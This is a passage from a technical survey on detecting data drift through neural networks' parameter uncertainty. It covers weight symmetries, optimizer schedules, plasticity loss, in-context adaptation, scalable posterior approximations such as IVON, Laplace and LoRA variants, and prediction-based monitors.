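A large network's parameters can move a long way without changing its predictions because many settings of its weights are equivalent. The training procedure can also move the weights when the data distribution has not changed, and tiny movements across millions or billions of parameters can add up. The network may adapt to a change without altering its weights, so its predictions can change while its parameters stay fixed. ERICS mostly avoids these problems because it uses a small probit model, trained by plain gradient steps at a constant rate. In a large network, they would remain even with enough memory to store a variance for every parameter.

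### Different weights, same function

Consider a hidden unit with a ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. With an input weight $w$ and an output weight $a$, the unit contributes $a\max(0,wx)$ to the output. If $w$ goes from 1 to 2 and $a$ from 1 to 0.5, the contribution is the same for every $x$. But if both weights keep a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence is

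$$\frac12\left(\frac{1^2}{0.1^2}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.1^2}\right)=62.5\text{ nats}.$$

The ERICS statistic is also 62.5. The function is unchanged only at the mean weights. If the standard deviations scale with the weights, to 0.2 and 0.05, the predictions averaged over the parameter distribution also stay the same, but both measures are 63.6.

The order of the units is arbitrary too. A layer's output is a sum with one term per unit,

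$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the activation function. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, reordering the units along with their weights leaves this sum unchanged. With 512 units, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits. Swapping two units with input weights of 1 and 2 and output weights of 1 and −1 gives a KL divergence of 500 nats if every standard deviation is 0.1.

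*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists many more such symmetries. An attention head, the part of a transformer that compares positions in a text, uses the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. If these matrices are 64 by 64, the weights can move in 4,096 independent directions without changing the function. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that these continuous symmetries are exact only in linear parts like attention heads, and that normalization layers and biases restrict them elsewhere.

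Ordinary training is unlikely to swap two units, because the weights of each would have to change a lot through small steps. Permutations matter mostly when an operator compares networks trained separately, for example before and after retraining from scratch. Rescaling can happen within a single run because weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate of $\eta$ and a weight decay of $\lambda$, the difference $w^2-a^2$ for a ReLU unit shrinks by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step, whatever the data. For $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it halves in about 3,500 steps. The weights can therefore move gradually from 2 and 0.5 back towards 1 and 1 even when the data stream is stable. This change would barely show up between consecutive batches, but it would show up in a comparison with a much older parameter distribution, which helps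 to detect slow drift.

The best remedy is to convert both networks to a standard form before comparing them. For ReLU units, this means rescaling each unit until its input and output weights have equal norms, then sorting the units by a fixed rule. The settings (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both become (1, 1), so the comparison no longer shows a false change. Zhao and colleagues describe similar conversions that remove duplicate peaks from the posterior of Bayesian neural networks. Another option is to align one network with the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does this for transformers, using a hierarchy of symmetries from permutations to general invertible matrices.

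Sorting has a drawback for a detector, though. If two units are almost tied under the sorting rule, a tiny change can swap them and make the sorted weights jump, even though the network is nearly the same. In attention heads, the conversion also mixes weights together, so independent Gaussians become correlated.

No standard form removes every equivalence. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the unit $\max(0,wx+b)$ with $w=0$ outputs zero whether $b$ is 0 or −1, and no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other. Other equivalences exist only at particular parameter values. If two hidden units are identical, changing their output weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the network's output the same, but the change counts as 16 nats when the standard deviations are 0.1. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) develops a representation of weights that respects the symmetries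 of many architectures, but it does not attempt to recover equivalences of this kind.

### Small movements that add up

Suppose a network has a billion parameters and each mean moves by 0.01 standard deviations per step. Each parameter adds only 0.00005 nats to the KL divergence, but the total is 50,000 nats. If this background total were constant, it would cancel when ERICS subtracts its earlier average from its current one. The table shows what happens when something changes. Its last column gives the ERICS sum before taking the absolute value.

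| What happens in one step | Effect on KL (nats) | Effect on the ERICS sum |
|---|---|---|
| Every mean moves by 0.01 standard deviations | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| All these movements become 1% larger | +1,005 | +1,005 |
| 1,000 of the means move by a full standard deviation | +500 | +500 |
| The movements vary independently, with the same average square | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |
| Every variance also falls by 0.01% | +2.5 | −50,000 |

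The 1,000 large movements are the signal a detector should find. Independent noise doesn't hide this signal, because the variations of a billion parameters largely average out, leaving a typical fluctuation of only 2.2 nats if the movements are Gaussian. But a change shared by all the parameters doesn't average out. If every step grows by 1%, the background rises by twice the size of the signal. Reporting the average per parameter doesn't help, because it divides both the increase and the signal by a billion.

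Shared changes are common because one setting scales every step. Most large networks use AdamW or a similar optimizer, which averages each parameter's recent gradients and divides by a running estimate of their typical size. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out the typical step per parameter when gradients are mostly noise:

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

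where $\beta_1$ sets how long the optimizer averages gradients. The size of the gradients doesn't appear. With the common value $\beta_1=0.9$, every parameter typically moves by about $0.23\eta$, so a change in the learning rate changes a billion movements in the same proportion. Many training runs begin with a warm-up that raises the learning rate steadily from zero. In the middle of a 500-step warm-up, between steps 250 and 300, the learning rate rises by 20% and the KL background by 44%.

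AdamW can also hide a drift. If a drift doubles the size of every gradient, the updates grow only until AdamW's running estimate of gradient size adjusts, which takes roughly 20 training steps at one common setting. The signal lasts longer if the gradients start to point in a consistent direction. Each update then approaches $\eta$, about 4.4 times its size under pure noise, and the KL contribution is 19 times as large.

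The last row of the table shows that ERICS can miss the background entirely. If every variance falls by 0.01% while the means move as before, the two effects cancel and the statistic is zero, although the KL divergence is still about 50,000 nats. A slightly larger fall in the variances, of 0.0101%, upsets this cancellation and lowers the sum to −500, but the 1,000 large movements then bring it back to exactly zero.

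A detector can remove most of the shared background by dividing each parameter's squared movement by the average for the whole network or its layer. A 1% change in all steps then has no effect, while the 1,000 displaced parameters stand out because each has moved 100 times as far as usual. By comparison, the largest of a billion independent Gaussian movements would be only about six times the typical one. However, the division also removes any drift that affects all parameters equally. The same 500 nats spread over the whole network would look exactly like a 0.5% increase in step size.

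Another remedy is to keep the background rate of turning constant. Kosson and colleagues tested optimizers that directly control how far each unit's weight vector turns per step, which also reduced the need for a warm-up. With such an optimizer, drift can't make the vectors turn faster, so a detector would have to look for vectors that keep turning in the same direction.

### Schedules, weight decay and optimizer state

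Gradients can grow late in training even when the data come from a single source. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens from one collection of educational web pages. The gradient norm more than doubled towards the end.

Defazio traces the increase to three ordinary parts of training. A normalization layer rescales the output of the layer before it, so doubling that layer's weights changes nothing. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weight vector, and every gradient step makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. For plain gradient descent, the two balance when

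$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $w$ the layer's weight vector. If the schedule cuts the learning rate to a quarter, this ratio doubles. Near the end of training, the learning rate approaches zero and the ratio that would balance the two effects shoots up, though the weights now move too slowly to reach it. A detector that reads the live network's gradients could mistake this for drift.

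The proposed correction multiplies the weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its maximum, which keeps the target ratio constant. It largely removed the increase in the language model and also lowered the loss. In an image classifier, it removed the sharp rise at the end but left a slow upward trend throughout training, which Defazio could not explain. The late rise depends on the length of the run, and a run of 10 billion tokens was too short to produce it.

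Training without a planned decline in the learning rate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which studies this approach, the gradient norm still more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05. It was steadier with 0.002, but according to the paper, larger values keep the size of the weights stable. An operator may therefore have to choose between a steady gradient norm and a steady weight size.

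The weights also keep turning after their size has settled. Kosson and colleagues calculated the typical angle per step under AdamW as

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta_1=0.9$, this angle is 0.19 degrees. They derived the formula for a random walk, in which the gradients contain no information, and found that it predicted the behaviour of real networks well. If noise alone drove the updates, a weight vector would be about 68 degrees from its starting direction after 10,000 steps. In a real network the data limit this movement somewhat, but the distance from an old reference can still grow for thousands of steps without any drift in the data.

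Restarting a run can cause a much larger jump. AdamW stores running averages of the gradients, and if a restart loses them, the first step moves every parameter by the full learning rate instead of about $0.23\eta$. In the billion-parameter example, the background would rise from 50,000 to 950,000 nats for that step, even though the data and objective are unchanged. A fresh warm-up avoids the jump by starting the learning rate near zero, but then causes the steady rise described above.

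An operator should at least log these settings alongside the parameters and distrust any alarm that coincides with a restart or a change of schedule. It is more reliable to compute score vectors on a frozen copy of the model, as Zhang and colleagues do. The copy's weights don't change, so schedules, optimizer state and shifts between equivalent parameter settings can't affect the scores. The scores come from the same kind of gradient calculation as training, so they add little computation when the model has to process the data anyway. A penalty on large weights shifts the average score away from zero even on the training data, so Zhang and colleagues include the penalty's gradient in the score to correct for this. The copy still needs the periodic replacement and recalibration described earlier.

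Someone who has to monitor the live weights could instead train a second copy of the network on archived data, starting from the same checkpoint with the same settings. Weight changes that appear in both copies are probably not due to the new data. This doubles the compute needed for training, and the comparison becomes less fair if the archive is so small that the second copy begins to memorize it.

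### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also weaken a network's response to new data, whether or not the data has drifted. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measured this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, using language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. The team recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell, then discarded the copy.

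At first, most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, presumably because knowledge of other languages helped. Eventually all the models got slower. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for the one with 83 million parameters. The team fitted a formula to the number of language blocks before the decline,

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

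where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters the formula predicts 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model tested. The fit also has several possible outliers, and the effect is small enough that differences between languages often obscured it.

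Three of the smaller models also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. They lost plasticity too, so the abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the model with 27 million parameters became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test. When the languages alternated, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

This can cause false alarms in a parameter-based detector, because the weights and activations change even when the stream is stable. If the network learns more slowly, its parameters may also change less after a real drift, so a threshold set early in training could become too high. This second effect is an inference, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured learning speed and didn't test any drift detector.

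None of the warning signs tested inside the networks worked for every network size. The average size of the weights usually grew, but in the model with 106 million parameters it fell steadily from the eighth cycle to the twentieth, while learning got worse. In the 53-million model it grew during the first seven cycles, while learning was still improving. That model also ended up with more than 95% of the units in its eighth layer nearly inactive. In the 12-million model, the share of inactive units stopped growing after the fifth cycle, but the model's ability to learn kept declining. The entropy of the attention heads, which measures how widely each head spreads its attention, was no more consistent. None of these quantities can therefore be relied on to correct a detector.

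The main remedies are meant to preserve plasticity, and include stronger weight decay, reinitializing inactive units, adding noise to the weights, and the soft resets of Galashov and colleagues. Without uncertainty estimates, the versions of soft resets with a separate reset rate for each parameter did considerably worse than those with one rate per layer. The Bayesian version didn't have this problem, and the team thinks this is because it estimates each parameter's uncertainty.

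But every reset changes the parameters. The earlier soft reset from 0.8 to 0.72 adds 0.32 nats for a single weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. The detector therefore has to take its reference after the reset, or it will report the reset as drift. Subtracting the reset's effect would also discard some evidence of drift, because the estimated amount of resetting often changes in response to new data.

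### Adaptation with fixed weights

A transformer can adapt to a change in the sequence it is reading without a training step, because the earlier data in the sequence (its context) affect its activations, which alter its next prediction. The weights stay the same, so the KL divergence between successive parameter distributions is zero.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues studied this in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), using small transformers similar to GPT-2. Each sequence contained 30 input-target pairs from a linear regression whose weights changed once. The change came at a random point between the 10th and 20th pairs during training, and always after the 12th pair in the test. They averaged the test errors over 5,000 sequences. Some versions of the network also received information about the timing of the change.

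When the regression changed, the error of the networks that had received no advance signal rose to almost ten times what it would have been with no information about either regression. A network that received the signal one step later recovered immediately. A network that never received it recovered after several more observations, without any change to its weights.

The team compared its networks with Bayesian model averaging, which considers every possible change point $k$ and combines the predictions:

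$$\hat y_t=\sum_k\alpha_k(t)\,m_k(t).$$

Here $m_k(t)$ is the prediction from the data after $k$, and $\alpha_k(t)$ is the probability that the change happened at $k$. Suppose one possible change point gives a prediction of 1 and another gives −1. If their probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the combined prediction moves from 0.8 to −0.8. Networks given only the possible range of change points had errors very close to this method's. The network given no information did about equally well, because it had learned the range from its training sequences. A second experiment, with sequences of 40 states from a changing linear system, gave similar results.

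Dudley and colleagues also proved that a transformer can approximate this calculation. In their construction, one layer adds up the statistics needed for regression over the sequence so far. The next layer subtracts the total at each candidate change point, leaving only the statistics for the data after that point. Further layers turn these into predictions and probabilities. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but does not establish that training will find them.

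An operator has to look within the sequence to detect this kind of change. Monitoring prediction errors is the simplest approach, though the network may recover after only a few bad predictions. Running Bayesian changepoint detection on the same sequence would give explicit probabilities of a change, but it requires a separate model of the data. Reading these probabilities from the network's activations would be more direct. In the theoretical construction, the activations contain them at the position where the network makes its prediction. But the experiments compared only predictions, so they don't show whether a trained network stores the probabilities in a readable form.

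Missing such a change may be harmless to an operator who only wants accurate predictions, since the network has already adapted. But the operator can't rely on that adaptation outside the conditions the network learned. The experiments with known answers covered only a single change, linear relations and a change point within the range used in training. If the network also keeps training, successful adaptation in context reduces the errors that drive its weight updates. This weakens the signal for a detector that reads the weights, so an operator looking for a broken sensor would have little evidence of one.

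An external warning of a shift can still help a network with fixed weights. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes that affected infectious diseases in Thailand between 1980 and 2021. Without retraining, this reduced the model's error by about 25% on the forecasts the changes affected most. Most of the benefit came in three-step-ahead forecasts made just before a change for dates after it. A drift detector would have been too late for those forecasts because it raises its alarm only after a change.

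## How much parameter uncertainty can a large network track?

A network with billions of parameters can keep a separate variance for each one using about as much memory as ordinary training. It can't keep all the correlations between them, only those within small parts of the network or along a limited number of directions. Posteriors of this kind have improved the calibration of language models with 3 billion parameters, but the main experiments did not test whether they can detect drift in such models.

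### The cost of storage

Storing one variance for each of a billion parameters takes 4 GB at four bytes per number. A full covariance matrix takes 4 exabytes, or about 2 if the software stores each covariance only once. A factor with 100 columns describes correlations along 100 directions and takes 400 GB. The full matrix is too large even for small networks. For an image classifier with about 99,000 parameters, Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, gives its size as around 40 GB.

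A detector also needs an earlier distribution to compare with the current one. If it compares consecutive steps and treats the weights as independent, it needs almost no extra memory, because the software can add each parameter's contribution to the total just before overwriting the old values. Comparing with a much older distribution helps to detect slow drift but requires a second set of means and variances, which takes 8 GB per billion parameters.

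### What separate variances lose

Suppose a linear model has one weight for "prize" and one for "click", each with a prior variance of 1. The noise variance is also 1, and the two words always occur together. After about 50 emails containing both, the variance of the sum of the weights falls from 2 to 0.02. The variance of their difference is still 2, because these emails contain no information about it.

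Now a drift moves the sum by 0.5 and leaves the variances alone. With the full covariance matrix, the KL divergence is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{2\times0.02}=6.25\text{ nats}.$$

Taken separately, each weight has a variance of $(0.02+2)/4=0.505$, and its mean moves by 0.25. Together, the two weights contribute only $0.25^2/0.505\approx0.12$ nats. This total barely reflects the drift because each weight is very uncertain on its own, even though the data determine their sum accurately.

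Many approximations instead use the inverse of each weight's curvature as its variance. This is the variance one weight would still have if the other were known, which is about 0.02 for both weights in the example.

| Change in the means | Full covariance | Separate marginal variances | Inverse curvature of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum moves by 0.5 | 6.25 nats | 0.12 nats | 3.16 nats |
| Difference moves by 0.5 | 0.06 nats | 0.12 nats | 3.16 nats |

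Inverse curvature recovers half of the signal, but it gives the same value when the difference moves, even though that movement doesn't change any prediction for these emails. A detector with separate variances therefore either misses important changes or reacts to harmless ones.

The approximations below differ in which correlations between parameters they keep. Any of them could supply the parameter distribution in BONE, the framework of Duran-Martin and colleagues.

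### Variances learned during training

A variational method fits a Gaussian to the weights while the network trains. The main large-scale example is IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) found that IVON matched or outperformed Adam when training GPT-2 and image networks from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation.

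IVON stores a mean $m$, an average gradient $g$ and an average curvature $h$ for each weight. The pseudocode in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) goes through these steps for every batch:

1. Draw a set of weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian, which has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss at $\theta$.
3. Estimate the curvature for each weight as $\hat h=\hat g\,(\theta-m)/\sigma^2$.
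4. Blend $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ into the running averages $g$ and $h$, with a small correction to $h$.
5. Move the mean by $-\alpha(g+\delta m)/(h+\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight decay, and set the variance to $\sigma^2=1/(\lambda(h+\delta))$.

The third step works because a curved loss has a different gradient on each side of the mean. If the loss for one weight is a parabola with curvature $c$, the gradient changes by $c(\theta-m)$ between $m$ and $\theta$. Multiplying this change by $(\theta-m)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over many draws of $\theta$ gives $c$.

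The number $\lambda$ acts as an effective sample size, and users often tune it for performance. If the variances stay the same, the KL divergence between successive distributions is

$$D_{KL}=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(h_i+\delta)(\Delta m_i)^2,$$

so a tenfold increase in $\lambda$ makes the same movement of the weights count ten times as much. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used $10^9$ for one model with 7 billion parameters and $10^{10}$ for another. An alarm threshold in nats would not transfer from one to the other.

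IVON's variances can also be slow to change. Venkatkrishna and colleagues give the new curvature estimate a weight of 0.0001 at each step, so $h$ would need about 6,900 steps to get halfway to its new level after a sudden change. Their reinforcement learning runs on mathematics lasted 559 steps, and at the end about 95% of the weight in $h$ was still on the initial constant. Over a run of that length, nearly all of the KL signal would have to come from the means.

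Some real drifts don't affect the curvature until the means move. In logistic regression, the curvature for a word in an email is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of spam. If the filter gives "prize" emails a 90% chance of being spam, the curvature is 0.09 whether the true rate is 90% or has fallen to 80%.

Training can also fail outright. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested IVON on a network with 83 weights and 200 observations. In 14 of 20 runs, IVON diverged and produced no usable posterior, even with settings chosen by exhaustive search. But in one successful run that the paper shows, IVON predicted better than the competing method outside the range of the training data. This comparison comes from a competitor and covers one tiny problem, so it doesn't overturn the results on large networks, but it suggests that an operator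 should check for divergence before trusting an alarm.

### Laplace approximations from curvature

A Laplace approximation estimates parameter uncertainty after ordinary training. It keeps the trained weights as the mean and makes another pass through the data to estimate the curvature of the loss around them. It then adds the prior precision to this curvature and inverts the sum to get a covariance matrix.

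The version that needs the least memory keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix and has the weakness shown in the table above. A Kronecker-factored version keeps some correlations within each layer but none between layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it stores one matrix for the inputs and one for the gradients at the outputs. Together they have about 34 million entries and take 134 MB, whereas the full covariance matrix for the layer would take about 1.1 petabytes.

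The standard method has no update rule for streaming data. An operator could add the curvature of each new batch to the old total, but like ordinary Bayesian updating, this would need a rule for forgetting old data.

What such a running total can detect depends on how the software calculates the curvature. The Fisher information averages over the labels that the model expects. For "prize" emails it is 0.09, and it stays at 0.09 when the spam rate falls from 90% to 80%, as long as the weights don't move. Some software uses the squared gradients for the recorded labels instead. Their average is also 0.09 before the drift, but it rises to

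$$0.8\times0.1^2+0.2\times0.9^2=0.17$$

afterwards. The second version can therefore respond to this drift before the model adapts, although it is no longer the quantity that the Fisher information defines.

Prediction can also require a lot of memory. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* that the usual procedure replaces the network with a linear approximation, which requires the gradient of every output with respect to every uncertain weight. With 3 million uncertain weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing these gradients for one prediction would take 1.2 TB. A detector that only compares parameter distributions could skip this step.

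### Low-rank Kalman filters

A Kalman filter updates its mean and covariance after every observation, which suits a data stream better than a single calculation after training. Duran-Martin describes a version called LoFi that can handle more parameters because it stores the precision matrix in the form

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\Upsilon+WW^\top.$$

Here $\Upsilon$ is diagonal, and $W$ has one row per weight and $d$ columns. In the two-weight example, setting each diagonal entry of $\Upsilon$ to 1 and using the single column $W=(7.04,\,7.04)^\top$ reproduces the full matrix, so moving the sum of the weights by 0.5 gives the correct 6.25 nats.

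Before each observation, LoFi adds the same constant to every weight's variance, so older observations gradually lose influence. It then approximates the network as linear around the current mean, uses the prediction error to update the mean, and adds one column to $W$ for each output. Finally, it keeps the $d$ strongest directions as columns and transfers the rest to the diagonal.

This transfer discards the correlations. If LoFi had no columns left for the two-weight example, it would give both weights a variance of about 0.02, as in the last column of the earlier table. Drift along a discarded direction may look much larger or smaller than it is. The strongest directions are those about which past data were most informative, but new drift can occur along other directions.

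The number of operations per observation grows with $D(d+o)^2$, where $D$ is the number of weights, $d$ the number of columns and $o$ the number of outputs. With a billion weights, 100 columns and one output, this is about $10^{13}$ operations, over a thousand times as many as an ordinary training step needs per token. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the new columns alone would take 400 TB before LoFi could discard any of them. Applying LoFi to a whole language model would therefore require a further approximation of the outputs.

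A subspace filter instead restricts how the weights can move. It sets $\theta=Az+\theta_*$, where $\theta_*$ is a fixed starting point and $z$ has perhaps 100 entries, and runs the Kalman filter on $z$. The covariance matrix for 100 entries takes 40 kB, but the matrix $A$ takes 400 GB for a billion weights. In the version Duran-Martin tested, $A$ comes from the main directions in which the weights moved during an initial training period. If a drift requires movement at right angles to all of these directions, $z$ can't represent it and the posterior doesn't directly show it.

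### Last-layer posteriors

*ARCADE* instead freezes the earlier layers and restricts the posterior to the last one, where a full covariance matrix can be practical. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and one output, the matrix takes 67 MB. The exact updates described earlier require Gaussian noise, but for classification a Kalman filter can use a linear approximation.

The saving is much smaller for the last layer of a language model. With 4,096 inputs and 100,000 output tokens, that layer has about 410 million weights, and their full covariance matrix would take about 0.67 exabytes. The method works best when a large network has a small output layer for a specific task, such as classifying emails.

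Freezing the earlier layers limits which shifts the last layer's posterior can detect. Suppose the frozen layers produce the same features for Portuguese newsletters and Portuguese invoices. If all the newsletters become spam and an equal number of invoices stop being spam, the last layer receives the same features with the same mixture of labels as before. The change therefore does not shift its posterior, although $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed for every one of these emails. If the earlier layers keep training instead, the features come to represent different things, so last-layer distributions from different times are no longer directly comparable.

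PULSE, another method in Duran-Martin's thesis, combines a full covariance matrix for the last layer with a subspace filter for the earlier layers. It updates both after every observation but treats the last layer's parameters as independent of the rest.

Duran-Martin compared the three methods on a stream of clothing images, using a small convolutional network called LeNet5. LoFi's accuracy hardly changed as the number of columns rose from 1 to 100, but its running time rose considerably. PULSE matched LoFi's accuracy in about half the time when it used 70 dimensions for the earlier layers. With ten or fewer dimensions, the subspace filter did no better than guessing, but with 100 or more it matched LoFi. A few correlations were therefore enough for predicting these images. Duran-Martin leaves transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to future work.

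### Posteriors over adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small update to it:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, the matrices $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Storing a variance for each entry takes 262 kB. Even a full covariance matrix for this adapter would take only 17 GB, though a large model can have dozens of adapters.

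A Bayesian version replaces $A$, $B$ or both with a distribution and, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes, averages predictions over several draws. The versions differ in what they treat as uncertain:

- IVON-LoRA, the method of Cong and colleagues, stores a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$ and $B$ and updates them as IVON does.
- Laplace-LoRA calculates a covariance matrix after training, usually with Kronecker factors.
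- BLoB learns variances during training, but only for $A$.
- The method in *BaLoRA* (2026) also treats only one of the matrices as random. The spread of each weight grows with its size and can depend on the current input.
- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) treats both matrices as random and uses a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian.
- *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) leaves the weights themselves certain and learns a distribution over which of the $r$ ranks should be active.

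These choices matter more for a detector than for a user who only wants good predictions. If only $A$ is random and a drift doubles $B$, the update to the network doubles while the distribution over $A$ stays the same. A detector that tracks a distribution over active ranks can likewise miss large changes within those ranks. If the spreads depend on the input, virtual drift could change the measured uncertainty without any training. A flexible distribution usually has no simple formula for the KL divergence, so a detector would have to estimate it from samples, which adds noise.

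All the adapter methods are limited by the adapter's rank. If the rank is 8 and a drift calls for a change in 20 independent directions, the adapter can follow at most 8 of them. The rest of the change shows up in the model's errors but not in its posterior. Adapters also have the kind of symmetry described earlier for attention heads, since doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged.

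Most of these methods learn from a fixed fine-tuning data set. To use them on a data stream, an operator would have to keep training the adapter and decide how quickly to discount older data. IVON-LoRA is the easiest to extend because it already updates the variances with every batch, whereas Laplace-LoRA would need another pass through the data for each new comparison.

### Evidence from calibration

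A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between the two. Cong and colleagues measured calibration on six sets of commonsense questions with Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the six sets, with five runs for each.

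| Training method for the adapters | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, no uncertainty | 79.5% | 18.7% |
| AdamW with Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 79.2% | 8.2% |
| AdamW with Laplace, diagonal | 76.4% | 19.9% |
| BLoB | 78.4% | 5.4% |
| IVON-LoRA | 80.7% | 10.1% |

With the Laplace method, keeping some correlations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and more than halved the calibration error. This is the best evidence at this scale that correlations matter. But IVON-LoRA, which also uses a separate variance for each weight, had the highest accuracy, so a diagonal approximation can work well when the network learns its variances during training. Some of its accuracy gain may come from an extra step in which Cong and colleagues set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero.

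There is similar evidence for models that combine images and text. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) trains them with IVON and uses the variance of their outputs to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

A well-calibrated posterior can still be a poor drift signal. These tests measure predictions averaged over the parameter distribution, and the probit examples showed that this distribution can change a lot while the averaged predictions stay the same.

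### Evidence from continual learning

The image experiments by Li and colleagues and by Galashov and colleagues showed that parameter uncertainty can help small networks adapt to new data. Venkatkrishna and colleagues provide a limited test, at a much larger scale, of whether variances learned in one stage of training help in the next.

Researchers trained OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, each with 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. The models first learned from about 2 million worked examples in mathematics, code and other subjects, then from reinforcement learning in which a program checked their answers. The new methods drew several versions of the network from the IVON posterior so that its attempts at a problem would differ more. Compared with a standard method using AdamW, the best of these methods raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% for OLMo and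 from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen. In a separate comparison over three random seeds, the average gain for OLMo was 0.9 percentage points.

IVON learned a variance for every parameter with the same amount of optimizer memory as AdamW and very little extra time. Drawing one network per step increased the time per step from 2.72 to 2.76 minutes on eight H200 graphics processors. Drawing four increased it to 4.18 minutes, mainly because the software for generating answers handles several versions of a model inefficiently.

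The learned variances seemed to help within the second stage. When the team replaced them with a single shared value of similar size, OLMo's accuracy fell to 42.1%, below the standard method. But carrying the variances over from the first stage gave no clear benefit over starting from a constant. At the end of the first stage, fewer than 8% of the curvature values differed from their initial constant by more than 10%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that the first stage was too short. The slow averaging of the curvature probably contributed too. With variances this uniform, the KL divergence is nearly a constant times the squared distance the weights have moved, so an ERICS-like detector would gain little from tracking the variances.

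Longer training could produce more informative variances. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters from scratch, using IVON for 100,000 steps on 50 billion tokens. A correction based on the posterior improved the model's predictions, but only about as much as tripling the batch size, which took the same amount of computation. The experiment measured how well the model learned one collection of web text, so it doesn't show whether the variances would respond to a different collection.

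### Missing tests of drift detection

Neither Cong and colleagues nor Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured how soon a change in the data, made at a known time, appeared in the parameter distribution. Their studies therefore provide no evidence that parameter uncertainty can detect drift in a large language model. The switch from worked examples to reinforcement learning was a known change in both the data and the objective, but the team did not measure how much the posterior moved across the switch or compare that movement with stable training.

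The closest evidence on language models comes from Han and colleagues' method, FiUni. But FiUni doesn't store a parameter posterior, so its results can't show whether tracking variances would help.

Researchers could use existing software to test directly whether tracking the variances improves detection. They could train adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model with IVON on a long stream and change the task at random, recorded times. They would set the alarm threshold using runs without task changes, with the same learning rate and $\lambda$. They could then compare detection delays and false alarms for the full KL divergence with those for the squared movement of the means alone. If the two performed equally well, there would be no need to store the variances for detection.

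## Do predictions reveal drift better than parameters?

Comparing predictions avoids the false alarms that a parameter monitor can raise when the weights change but the predictions don't. Whether it detects drift better overall is unknown, because the main studies of prediction monitors did not test a parameter monitor on the same network. Without labels, a prediction monitor of a frozen model also can't detect drift that changes only the labels.

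The simplest prediction monitor keeps a fixed set of $n$ probe inputs. It runs an older and a newer copy of the model on all of them and averages the KL divergence between their class probabilities:

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\big(p_{new}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{old}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big).$$

If two sets of weights define the same function, $D$ is zero. The rescaled ReLU unit that added 62.5 nats to the parameter divergence therefore adds nothing to $D$.

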